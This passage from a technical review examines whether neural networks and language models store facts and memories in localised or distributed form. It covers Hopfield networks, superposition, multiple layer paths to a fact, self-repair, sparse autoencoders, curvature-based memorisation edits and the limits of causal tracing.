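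To recall a memory, each unit adds up the values of the other units, multiplied by the connecting weights, and takes the sign of the total. Suppose the network is in pattern A. If unit i counted itself too, the total would be 8Aᵢ from the part of the weights that stores A, and nothing from the parts that store B and C, because they are orthogonal to A. Its own share of that total would be 3Aᵢ, which we subtract because no unit connects to itself:

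input to unit i = 8Aᵢ − 3Aᵢ = 5Aᵢ

Every input has the right sign, so the pattern is stable, and the same holds for B and C. Deleting one connection changes the inputs to the two units at its ends by at most 3. Each input keeps the right sign and a size of at least 2, so all three memories remain stable after the loss of any single connection.

Larger networks behave similarly. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five random patterns, the network settled into the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when up to five units started with the wrong value. He also calculated that errors increase only slowly as more connections fail.

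Adding too many memories does far more harm than losing connections. In a network of 100 units, five random patterns were almost always stable, but when there were fifteen, about half changed into something quite different. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains why. If the correct signal to a unit has size 1, the other memories add noise with a variance of p/N, where p is the number of random patterns and N is the number of units. When p is 0.138N, this noise alone would flip only about 0.4% of the units, but each flipped unit adds to the noise that the others receive. Above roughly 0.138N patterns, the network loses nearly all its memories at once.

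Storage in the eight-unit network is about as spread as it can be, yet the network has learned no rule. It recalls what we put in, with one qualification. Dehghani points out that Hopfield networks also have stable states that nobody stored, including majority votes over stored patterns. In our example, the majority of A, B and C at each unit is:

M = (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1)

If the network starts in M, it stays there. The inputs to units 1 and 8 are 9 times their values in M, but the input to each other unit only equals that unit's value. M is therefore more fragile than the stored patterns. For instance, deleting the connection between units 2 and 7 is enough to destroy it.

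### When the same network generalises

According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), for most of the field's history researchers treated states like M as defects to remove. Whether M is a defect depends on what A, B and C represent. M is a false memory if they are unrelated memories, but if they are features that occur in many examples, M is a new example built from familiar features, and a network that accepts it has generalised.

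Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, tested this in networks of 32,000 units. They used a set of random patterns as features. To make each example, they added a few features together, each with a random sign, and took the sign of the sum at every unit. They stored only the examples, not the features, using Hopfield's ordinary rule.

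When Kalaj and colleagues stored only a few examples, the network remembered each one. As they added more, the individual memories became unstable. With still more examples, the features became stable. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) had already reported this effect for examples that combine all the features. As the number of examples grew further, the stored examples became stable again, and at about the same point so did examples built from the same features but never stored.

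At the end of this process, the network still has the same units and storage rule, and its memories are just as spread out, but the data is different. Each feature recurs in many examples, so its contributions to the weights add up, while the accidental correlations between examples mostly cancel out. Once the features are stable, mixtures of them can become stable too, including mixtures that were not in the training data. When each example combined more features, the network needed more training data to reach this point.

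Kalaj and colleagues tested generalisation by starting the network at an unseen example and checking whether it stayed there. This shows that the network accepts new combinations, but not that it can work out the answer to a new question.

Similar merging occurs when the stored examples are noisy copies of an underlying pattern. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) describes a phase in which the underlying patterns are stable but the individual noisy copies are not. One such stable state can represent many related examples. However, *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) notes that with only a moderate number of copies, the network may retain neither the examples nor the underlying pattern.

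### More facts than neurons

Another argument for shared storage is that language models have too few neurons to dedicate separate ones to every fact they can reproduce. Dai and colleagues found about four knowledge neurons for each of 27,738 facts. Without sharing, those facts would need about 115,000 neurons, but the MLP layers of their model had only 36,864.

Hinton and colleagues worked out how sharing can create room. Imagine a middle layer between the spelling of words and their meanings. Each middle unit responds to a set of w words and supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any of them. Each word activates u middle units, and a feature of meaning turns on only if all u of them support it. If a given feature occurs in a fraction p of all words, the chance that it turns on by mistake is:

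f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

The inner term, (1 − p)^(w−1), is the chance that none of the other words in one unit's set has the feature. If p = 0.01, w = 40 and u = 10, a single unit wrongly supports the feature about 32% of the time, but all ten do so only about once in 78,000 cases, so the combination of active units is far more specific than any one unit. With these values, the layer can handle w/u = 4 words per unit.

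The argument for superposition uses directions instead of sets of units. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more if the angles can deviate slightly. For two random directions in the layer, the chance that their cosine similarity exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−nε²/2), so at least exp(nε²/4) directions can fit without any pair exceeding ε. A layer of 4,096 neurons therefore has room for at least 28,000 directions with cosines below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with cosines below 0.2.

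A network cannot use all these directions at once. If k random directions are active at full strength across n neurons, reading one back gives a typical error of about √(k/n). With 4,096 neurons, this is 0.16 for 100 active directions and 0.49 for 1,000. The scheme suits factual knowledge because any one passage of text concerns only a tiny share of what a model has learned.

Capacity is a strong argument against giving each fact its own neuron, but a weak argument for spreading each fact across many neurons. If each fact used two neurons, a layer of 4,096 neurons would have nearly 8.4 million different pairs available. Spreading memories out also doesn't always increase the number a network can store. A classical Hopfield network stores fewer random patterns than it has units, although each pattern includes a value for every unit.

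### Several routes to one fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers the most direct recent evidence for the delocalised view in language models. Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process a subject's name before the model can state a fact about it. They studied two open models with eight billion weights each, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model that it answered correctly with a single token.

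One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The procedure has two parts:

1. Locking finds the point at which the model has processed the name enough. The researchers take the vectors at the name's position after some layer and copy them, unchanged, into all later layers at that position. They look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" under this treatment.

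2. Isolating finds out which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers choose a few layers and pass the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through those layers only. In the layers between, they insert vectors from a run about Bill Gates, for whom the answer would be "English". If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

The search starts from the name's embedding, its vector before the first layer, and skips as many layers as it can at every step. In Hochman and colleagues' example, it can jump to layer 4 but not to layer 5, because that changes the answer to "English". From layer 4 it can jump to layer 8. The remaining layers form a minimal path. To look for alternative paths, they ran the search again and let it continue past the layer found by locking.

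| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean length of primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean layer at which primary path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean layer at which alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

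In most cases, no single layer was enough, and the model could usually reach the answer by more than one path. For about a third of the prompts in each model, a path that combined the early steps of the primary path with the later steps of the alternative one also worked. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading".

The results for LLaMA are weaker evidence against that view than this suggests. Two-thirds of its primary paths skipped no layers, and the average across all its primary paths was only 0.7 skipped layers. A typical primary path in LLaMA runs almost unbroken through the first five or six of 32 layers, which resembles the band of layers that Meng and colleagues described. Qwen's paths, which skipped two layers on average, are better evidence that the relevant layers need not be neighbours.

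Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers on these alternative paths when nobody intervenes, or whether they are leftovers from training. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path instead of vectors about another person, the average end point moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, but the number of layers on the path hardly changed. However, the search tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so it may well have missed other paths.

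A layer on a path may supply part of the fact, convert the subject's vector into a form that a later layer can use, or pass information on to later words. In LLaMA, about half the primary paths needed at least one layer to pass information on to later words. A path of six layers therefore doesn't mean that the fact is stored in six pieces. Because each layer contains roughly 200 million weights, the method also can't show whether the fact occupies a few neurons or many within a layer.

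### Repair after damage

Alternative routes can hide the effect of an ablation. If a component normally adds 3 to an answer's score, and removing it causes another component to add an extra 2, the score falls by only 1, and the first component looks a third as important as it was.

Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier discoveries of this kind of self-repair. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small, which are attention heads that take over a task when researchers disrupt the heads that normally perform it. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named the "hydra effect", in which ablating one component causes others to compensate.

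Self-repair makes small ablation effects hard to interpret. When Dai and colleagues suppressed a fact's knowledge neurons, most of the answer's probability remained. That remainder may have come from parts of the network that were already contributing or from parts that became active only after the suppression. But self-repair does not by itself show that a model stores facts in several places. The backup heads in GPT-2 small copied a name already in the prompt, so they duplicated an operation rather than a stored fact.

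Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence for duplicated facts in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*. They studied separate sets of neurons that can each express the same fact but also help store different facts, which they call degenerate knowledge neurons. One set might support both a COVID-19 fact and the capital of China, while another supports the same COVID-19 fact and the capital of the United States. If the two sets had identical functions, they would simply be redundant. The term "degenerate" comes from biology, where it means that structurally different parts can do the same job.

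To find such sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, Chen and colleagues took each fact's knowledge neurons and grouped those with strong connections between them. They kept a group only if activating it gave the right answer a high enough probability. They then suppressed more and more of a fact's groups. The answer's probability fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained, but the total drop was roughly 40% to 60% once all were suppressed.

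This pattern would be expected if each group can substitute for the others. The evidence is less clear in the larger model, LLaMA2-7B. Chen and colleagues measured how far the final drop stood out from the earlier ones, in standard deviations. In GPT-2, the groups found by their method averaged 26.82, compared with 8.71 for the next best method. In LLaMA2-7B, the scores were 11.63 and 10.50. Even with every group suppressed, about half of the answer's probability remained, so these neurons do not account for all of the model's support for a fact.

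### Can better directions make knowledge compact again?

Defenders of localisation can reply that knowledge only looks spread out because researchers describe it neuron by neuron. The eight-unit network supports this reply. Multiplying its table of weights by pattern A gives 5A, so A is an eigenvector of the weights, as are B and C. Each pattern is spread over all eight units and has a participation ratio of 8, but if we rotate the axes so that three of them run along A, B and C, each memory occupies a single axis.

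Distributed alignment search applies this idea to trained networks. The researcher proposes a variable that the network might compute and lets an algorithm find the direction in activation space that best matches it. The test is a form of activation patching that transplants only the part of the activations that lies along that direction. If h is the vector from the first run, h′ the vector from the second, and u a direction of length 1, the network continues with:

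h_new = h + ((h′ − h)·u)u

Suppose the variable is the sum of two neurons' activations, so that u = (1, 1)/√2. With h = (3, 1) and h′ = (0, 2), the new vector is (2, 0). Its sum, 2, comes from the second run, and the difference between the neurons, also 2, comes from the first. The transplant therefore changes the sum without changing the difference, even though both activations change. If the network's answer then changes as it should if the network uses the sum, this is evidence that it does.

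Researchers applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, which had to say whether a price lay between two limits. They found two yes-or-no variables that explained the model's behaviour. Each was spread over many neurons but could be described compactly using suitable directions. However, later work showed that a successful transplant may not reveal how the network usually produces its answer, because moving activations along a learned direction can change the answer by switching on a pathway that is normally dormant.

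Distributed alignment search requires the researcher to propose the variable. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the directions without such guidance. In symbols, they re-describe an activation vector x as:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here the d's are the learned directions, together called a dictionary, and the f's, which cannot be negative, measure how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty, typically λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m), which keeps most of the f's at zero. Some of the directions correspond to recognisable concepts, and amplifying them can change a model's output in the expected way.

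Studies from 2025 and 2026 have raised serious doubts about these dictionaries. In one comparison, largely random dictionaries did as well as fully trained ones on several benchmarks of interpretability, probing and causal editing. On artificial data with known features, sparse autoencoders could approximate the activations well while missing many of the true features. A poor choice of λ can also mix features that tend to occur together into one direction. In other experiments, dictionaries that worked on familiar data failed when known features appeared in new combinations.

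The eight-unit network shows why the right directions can be hard to identify. Multiplying the weights by A + B gives 5(A + B), so this mixture is an eigenvector just as A and B are. We can tell from the eigenvectors alone that the memories lie in a certain three-dimensional space, but not which three directions in it we stored. Here we can identify them from our list of the stored patterns, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

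Even a reliable direction would describe the model's activations, not the weights, where facts must be stored. In *Fact Finding*, for example, Nanda and colleagues could read each athlete's sport from a direction in the activations but could not explain how the model looked it up.

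## The view that memories are narrow and general skills are shared

We can also sort a network's knowledge by how many inputs use each part of it. On this view, a general skill such as forming grammatical sentences relies on directions that many inputs share, while a memorised passage relies on narrow directions that few other inputs use. If so, researchers could separate memories from skills without first finding the layer or neuron that holds either. A memory could still occupy few components or many.

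### Networks that can only memorise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared image classifiers that could learn a rule with classifiers that had to memorise because some or all of their training labels were shuffled. After training, the researchers switched off more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. A unit was a single neuron in the simplest network and a feature map, the output of one learned image filter, in the others.

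Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true ones. This happened with handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and the much larger ImageNet collection. On the first two, the memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, so the result doesn't depend on treating each unit separately.

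Morcos and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on true labels. They trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

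They described memorising networks as more reliant on single directions, and explained this by the capacity that memorising takes up. A network that stores labels one by one has no rule to compress them, so it uses more of its capacity and random damage is more likely to hit a part in use. The experiment therefore shows that memorising networks have less spare capacity, but not that any particular memory is stored in one place.

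Morcos and colleagues also found that what activates a unit does not show how important it is. Units that responded mainly to one class of image mattered no more than others, and in the CIFAR-10 networks they tended to matter less. To find out whether a part of the network is narrow, we have to measure how much the network relies on it for different inputs.

### A few neurons for a wrong label

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured this for individual memories. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. Then, for each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, they switched off neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed. At each step they chose the neuron that seemed to matter most to that image and least to a random batch of others. A "neuron"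 here was usually a whole feature map.

Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less harm to performance on the rest of the training set, as we would expect if memories are narrow. The neurons were scattered over several layers, mostly the same layers for both kinds of image. This contradicted a common belief that networks memorise difficult examples in their last few layers.

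Despite the figure of 5.1, a memory may be spread across many more than five neurons. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.1 to the score for the memorised label, giving a total of 5, and the next-best label scores 4.6. Removing five of the neurons lowers the total to 4.5 and changes the answer, although the other 45 still support the memory.

Maini and colleagues also found signs that memories and general knowledge compete for the same weights. For most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels, the weight changes that would help with mislabelled images pointed in nearly the opposite direction to those that would help with the rest, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer. If the two groups had used entirely separate weights, the similarity would have been zero.

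*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in the Pythia family of language models. Training on other text tends to erase sequences that a model can recite, which explains why these sequences need so many repetitions in the training data. Memories would not fade in this way if they were stored entirely in weights that other text left unchanged, so at least during training, they must depend partly on shared weights.

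### Giving each example its own neurons

Maini and colleagues then tried to make the separation cleaner with a training method they call example-tied dropout. In each layer, some neurons are always active. Each training example also has a small set of memorisation neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. Regularities can build up in the always-active neurons, while the memorisation neurons can store a label that no regularity explains. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorisation neurons.

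| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The table shows accuracy before and after this step, with mislabelled images scored against their wrong labels. The network forgot nearly all the wrong labels and became slightly more accurate on new images. It also forgot 9% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Most of the correctly labelled images that the networks forgot were ambiguous or unusual, or had a wrong label in the original dataset, so a network would plausibly have had to memorise them too.

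Example-tied dropout shows that a network can keep its memories in separate neurons if training forces it to, but not that ordinary training separates them. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) adapted the idea to language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, giving each repeated text its own set of neurons. After ordinary training, the models' loss, or prediction error, was far lower on repeated stories than on unseen ones. Switching off the neurons assigned to repeated texts closed more than half of this gap, and the models still predicted new text at least as well as ordinarily trained ones. Ghosal and colleagues also found that in ordinary training, memories of natural text become entangled with general language ability.

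### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for narrow directions in the weights, rather than the activations, of models that had no special neurons for memories.

Their measure was loss curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when we move the weights in a given direction. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, moving the weights a small distance δ along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about:

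½hδ²

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 when the curvature is 1.

Earlier researchers had found that individual memorised examples have high curvature, because exact recall breaks down when the weights change slightly. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that when image generators begin to memorise, the training images they copy have higher curvature than those they do not. But Merullo and colleagues argued that memorised material has low curvature when the curvature is averaged over many examples.

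To see how both can be true, imagine a model that has memorised 100 examples. Each example has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and zero along the private directions of the others. All 100 examples also use one shared direction, each with a curvature of 10. Averaging over the examples gives:

- private direction: (100 + 0 + 0 + … + 0) / 100 = 1
- shared direction: (10 + 10 + 10 + … + 10) / 100 = 10

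A single memorised example is ten times as sensitive along its private direction as along the shared one. Averaged over examples, however, the shared direction has ten times the curvature of a private one. Merullo and colleagues write that the private directions largely cancel out, but it is more accurate to say that averaging dilutes them, because the curvature estimates are never negative and so cannot cancel.

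### Estimating the curvature

Measuring curvature in full requires a number for every pair of weights, which comes to 1.6 quadrillion numbers for a single matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 weights. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. For a matrix of this size, K-FAC needs only two tables with 116 million numbers in total.

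For one token of text, let a be the vector of activations that enters a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. Choose an output direction u and an input direction v, both of length 1. If we add a small multiple t of the matrix uvᵀ to W, the output moves by t(v·a)u. The loss therefore changes at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The Fisher information, a standard substitute for curvature, is the average square of this rate:

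curvature along uvᵀ = average of (u·g)²(v·a)²

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

curvature along uvᵀ ≈ [average of (u·g)²] × [average of (v·a)²]

The two averages come from two covariance matrices, A for the activations and G for the gradients. Merullo and colleagues used them to edit a model in four steps:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and computed A and G for the MLP weight matrices. For the gradients, they used tokens sampled from the model's own predictions as the targets.
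2. They found the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G, with eigenvalue λᵢ, combines with each eigenvector vⱼ of A, with eigenvalue μⱼ, to give a weight direction uᵢvⱼᵀ with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
3. They rewrote W as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. They kept the directions with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, and set all other coefficients to zero.

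For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for the gradients and 4 and 1 for the activations, the four directions have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first direction accounts for 60% of this, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature removes the other three, however large their coefficients in W.

*AI Engram* (2026) says that K-FAC makes two assumptions, that each layer can be treated separately and that, within a layer, the incoming activations are independent of the gradients. The second assumption matters particularly for memories. Suppose u·g and v·a both equal 1 for one example in 100 and 0 for all others. The true average of their product is 1/100, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages and gives 1/10,000. If both equal 1 for every example, K-FAC gives the correct value of 1. K-FAC can therefore make narrow directions look flatter than they are. This may help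 to separate them from shared directions, but it also exaggerates the contrast.

### Removing the flat directions

Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly memorised text activates different directions in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights and public training data. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations from memorised text were 23.1% stronger than those from other text along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature. Along the tenth with the highest curvature, activations from other text were 26% stronger. Both kinds of text therefore activate both low-curvature and high-curvature directions, but in different proportions.

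They then edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of each MLP's weight matrices. They gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of historical quotations, which they had not used to choose their settings.

The table compares this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove. The singular-value edit ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along each one, without measuring curvature.

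| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training text recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Low singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The result for the quotations supports the idea that many memories have something in common that can be used to suppress them without first listing them. However, the edit also increased perplexity by 20%. In a few informal tests, the edited model could still recite the opening of the US Constitution but could not continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth* past its first line.

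The singular-value edit did about as well in this model, so these figures do not show that curvature is needed to find memories. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may select many of the same directions, but they did not test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, where recitation of quotations fell to 27.7% with the curvature edit and 39.6% with the singular-value edit.

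The curvature edit also did better than the singular-value edit in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Removing low-curvature directions from the first and last MLP layers cut the share of mislabelled images given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit suppressed the random labels equally well, but recovered only 58.9% of the true labels and barely improved accuracy on new images. The network had evidently learned enough to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels overrode that knowledge.

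Applying the edit does not require a list of memorised material. However, Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account by the same team, explains that they used a small set of known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove. The experiments therefore do not show that curvature alone is enough to find a model's memories.

### From recitation to logic

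Many of the tasks that language models do fall between pure recitation and pure reasoning. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on several kinds of task and compared its scores with the original model's. The tasks included open-book questions, where the prompt contains a text with the answer, and closed-book questions, where the model must recall the fact from its weights.

| Task | Share of original performance retained |
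|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

Accuracy at evaluating Boolean expressions, such as "not True and False", even rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The gap between open-book and closed-book accuracy suggests that the edit damaged access to stored facts more than the ability to understand a question and use a text.

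Among facts, scores fell most for rare kinds. Scores on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points. The score for naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest relations in the test, fell by 78% relative to the original. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations using results from an earlier model with different training data, so the order only roughly reflects how often each kind of fact appeared in OLMo-2's training data. Still, the pattern suggests that some facts depend on narrow directions much more than others.

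Mathematics is harder to explain. In one arithmetic problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and set up the right addition, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. A model of this size may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate with a general procedure that requires precise directions few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

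### Rarely used or memorised?

The difficulty with arithmetic arises because average curvature depends on how many inputs use a direction and how sensitive each input is to it. It does not directly measure whether the network learned a rule or memorised an example. In the earlier illustration with 100 examples, a general rule that only two examples use, with a curvature of 10 each, would average 0.2, which is lower than the average of 1 for each private memory. A memorised passage that appears in 20 examples, with a curvature of 100 each time, would average 20, twice the average for the shared skill. An edit based on curvature would then remove the rule and keep the passage.

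Two recent papers give further reason not to treat flat directions as memories. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested older methods that suppress recitation by removing neurons or weights from small models, and found that they also lowered accuracy substantially, especially on mathematical tasks that need a precise procedure. A loss of mathematical ability after such an edit therefore does not imply that the model had memorised the answers.

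*CurvDelta* (2026) used low-curvature directions to teach a model new skills. In Gemma-3-1B, ordinary additional training in mathematics raised accuracy on a set of word problems from 0% to 36.9%, but reduced accuracy on a trivia test from 35.7% to 22.5%. When the researchers confined the weight changes to low-curvature directions, the model learned nearly as much mathematics and lost less general knowledge. The model's existing knowledge seems to make little use of these directions, which leaves room to learn something new, and that may well be a general skill.

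### A test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the curvature claim in networks small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They trained two sets of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. To force memorisation, they added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the first set's training data and gave wrong labels to 10% of the ordinary photographs in the second's.

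For the noise images, the claim held in the first layer. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only about 45 of that layer's highest-curvature directions, the network classified ordinary photographs almost as well as before but gave the memorised label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so curvature could not separate the two.

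They also measured directly how many training examples contribute to the curvature of each direction. If cᵢ is the contribution of example i, and n is the number of examples, their measure is:

Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

This is the participation ratio applied to examples instead of components, so it measures sharing rather than spread. It equals 1 when all examples contribute equally and 1/n when only one of the n examples contributes. In the networks that had learned noise images, it fell about tenfold from the highest-curvature directions of the first layer to the lowest. Ordinary photographs contributed most to the high-curvature directions and noise images to the low-curvature ones, as the view predicts. But in the networks with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across the whole range of curvature. The difference may arise because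 a mislabelled photograph of a dog has much in common with other photographs of dogs, whereas a noise image has little in common with any other image.

Wrong labels also made the result depend on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to measure curvature. When they used only correctly labelled images, the high-curvature directions across the whole network mainly supported the true classification task. When they included mislabelled images, this separation no longer appeared across the whole network, although some individual layers still showed it. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on ordinary training text, in which memorised passages are probably much rarer than one in ten, so this problem may have affected their results less.

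The view fit the results better in a small transformer that had to work out a hidden rule from examples in its prompt. The network first learned to infer new rules, then memorised those in its training data and became worse at inferring others. Removing low-curvature directions from an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability but made the network worse at the memorised rules. The same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse.

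Bernstein and colleagues explain with a simple linear model why such edits can both help and harm. Each example has r useful features and d random ones, which act as a barcode that identifies it. The model learns from n examples, some with wrong labels, and uses the barcodes to fit the errors. On new examples the barcodes carry no information, so deleting their weights after training reduces the average squared error by:

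(variance of the label noise) × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 10 useful features, 100 barcode features and 211 examples, the fraction is 100/100, so the error falls by the full variance of the noise. With 1,111 examples, it falls by a tenth of that, because the model is less likely to fit coincidences.

In a real network, nobody can tell in advance which directions are barcodes. We can rank directions by the variance of the data along them, but if each barcode feature has a variance of 1, a useful feature stands out only when its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.7 with 211 examples. Weaker features mix with the barcodes, so removing the lowest-ranked directions also removes some useful knowledge. When few labels are wrong, removing any directions makes the predictions worse.

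### Narrow memories can still be widely spread

None of these experiments shows that a memory occupies only a few components. A single direction in a weight matrix can involve every neuron in the layer, and the edit to OLMo-2 removed many directions from three layers. Merullo and colleagues think that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed. Goodfire claims only that large collections of memories occupy a common region of the curvature range, wherever they are in the network. Bernstein and colleagues describe memorisation in their networks as "both diffuse and localizable", and caution that the pattern across layers may be quite different in larger models.

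*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives an example of memories that are widely spread but mostly separate from general ability. The researchers removed about 61% of the attention heads in GPT-2 XL, chosen to preserve its performance on Wikipedia text. In one test, the number of training sequences the model recited fell from 5,590 to 315, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing different sets of heads also reduced recitation substantially, and the researchers take this as evidence that memories are distributed across attention heads rather than held in one small group. Some other ways of removing heads also reduced recitation but severely damaged the model's ability to predict text. Those results don't show that memories are narrow, because a model that can barely predict text will fail to recite its training data in any case.

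## Does tracing or editing a fact show where it is stored?

Much of the case for locating facts in particular layers rests on one inference. Researchers trace a fact to a layer, edit that layer, see the model's answer change, and conclude that the layer stored the fact. Meng and colleagues argued in this way for the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. The conclusion is safe only if several other things are true:

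- The trace reflects the model rather than the design of the test.
- Edits work better where tracing finds a strong effect than where it finds a weak one.
- The same edits would do worse at places chosen at random.
- The method finds the same place however someone words the question.

Researchers have tested each of these assumptions, and all of them have run into trouble.

### How the design of the test changes the trace

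In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues hid the subject of a sentence by adding random noise to its name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the name, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

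The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a replaced name. Restoring more or fewer layers at once still gave a peak two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced name.

One likely reason is that the two tests remove different information. The Colosseum is also a famous landmark in a European capital, so after replacement only layers that help to tell Paris from Rome can restore the answer. After noise, a layer can also appear important because it restores the general information that the sentence is about a landmark. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the later layers by giving them inputs unlike any they normally receive. In GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head appear to harm a task that it normally helps with. They recommend replacing names, but they do not dismiss the results from noise. In some arithmetic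 tasks, replacement produced the sharper peak.

The measure of success matters too. Before computing probabilities, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates and the logit for "Paris" exceeds that for "Rome" by d, then:

P(Paris) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose that d is −4 in the corrupted run and that restoring either of two layers raises it by 2.

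| Restored | d | P(Paris) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 1.8% |
| One layer | −2 | 11.9% |
| Both layers | 0 | 50.0% |

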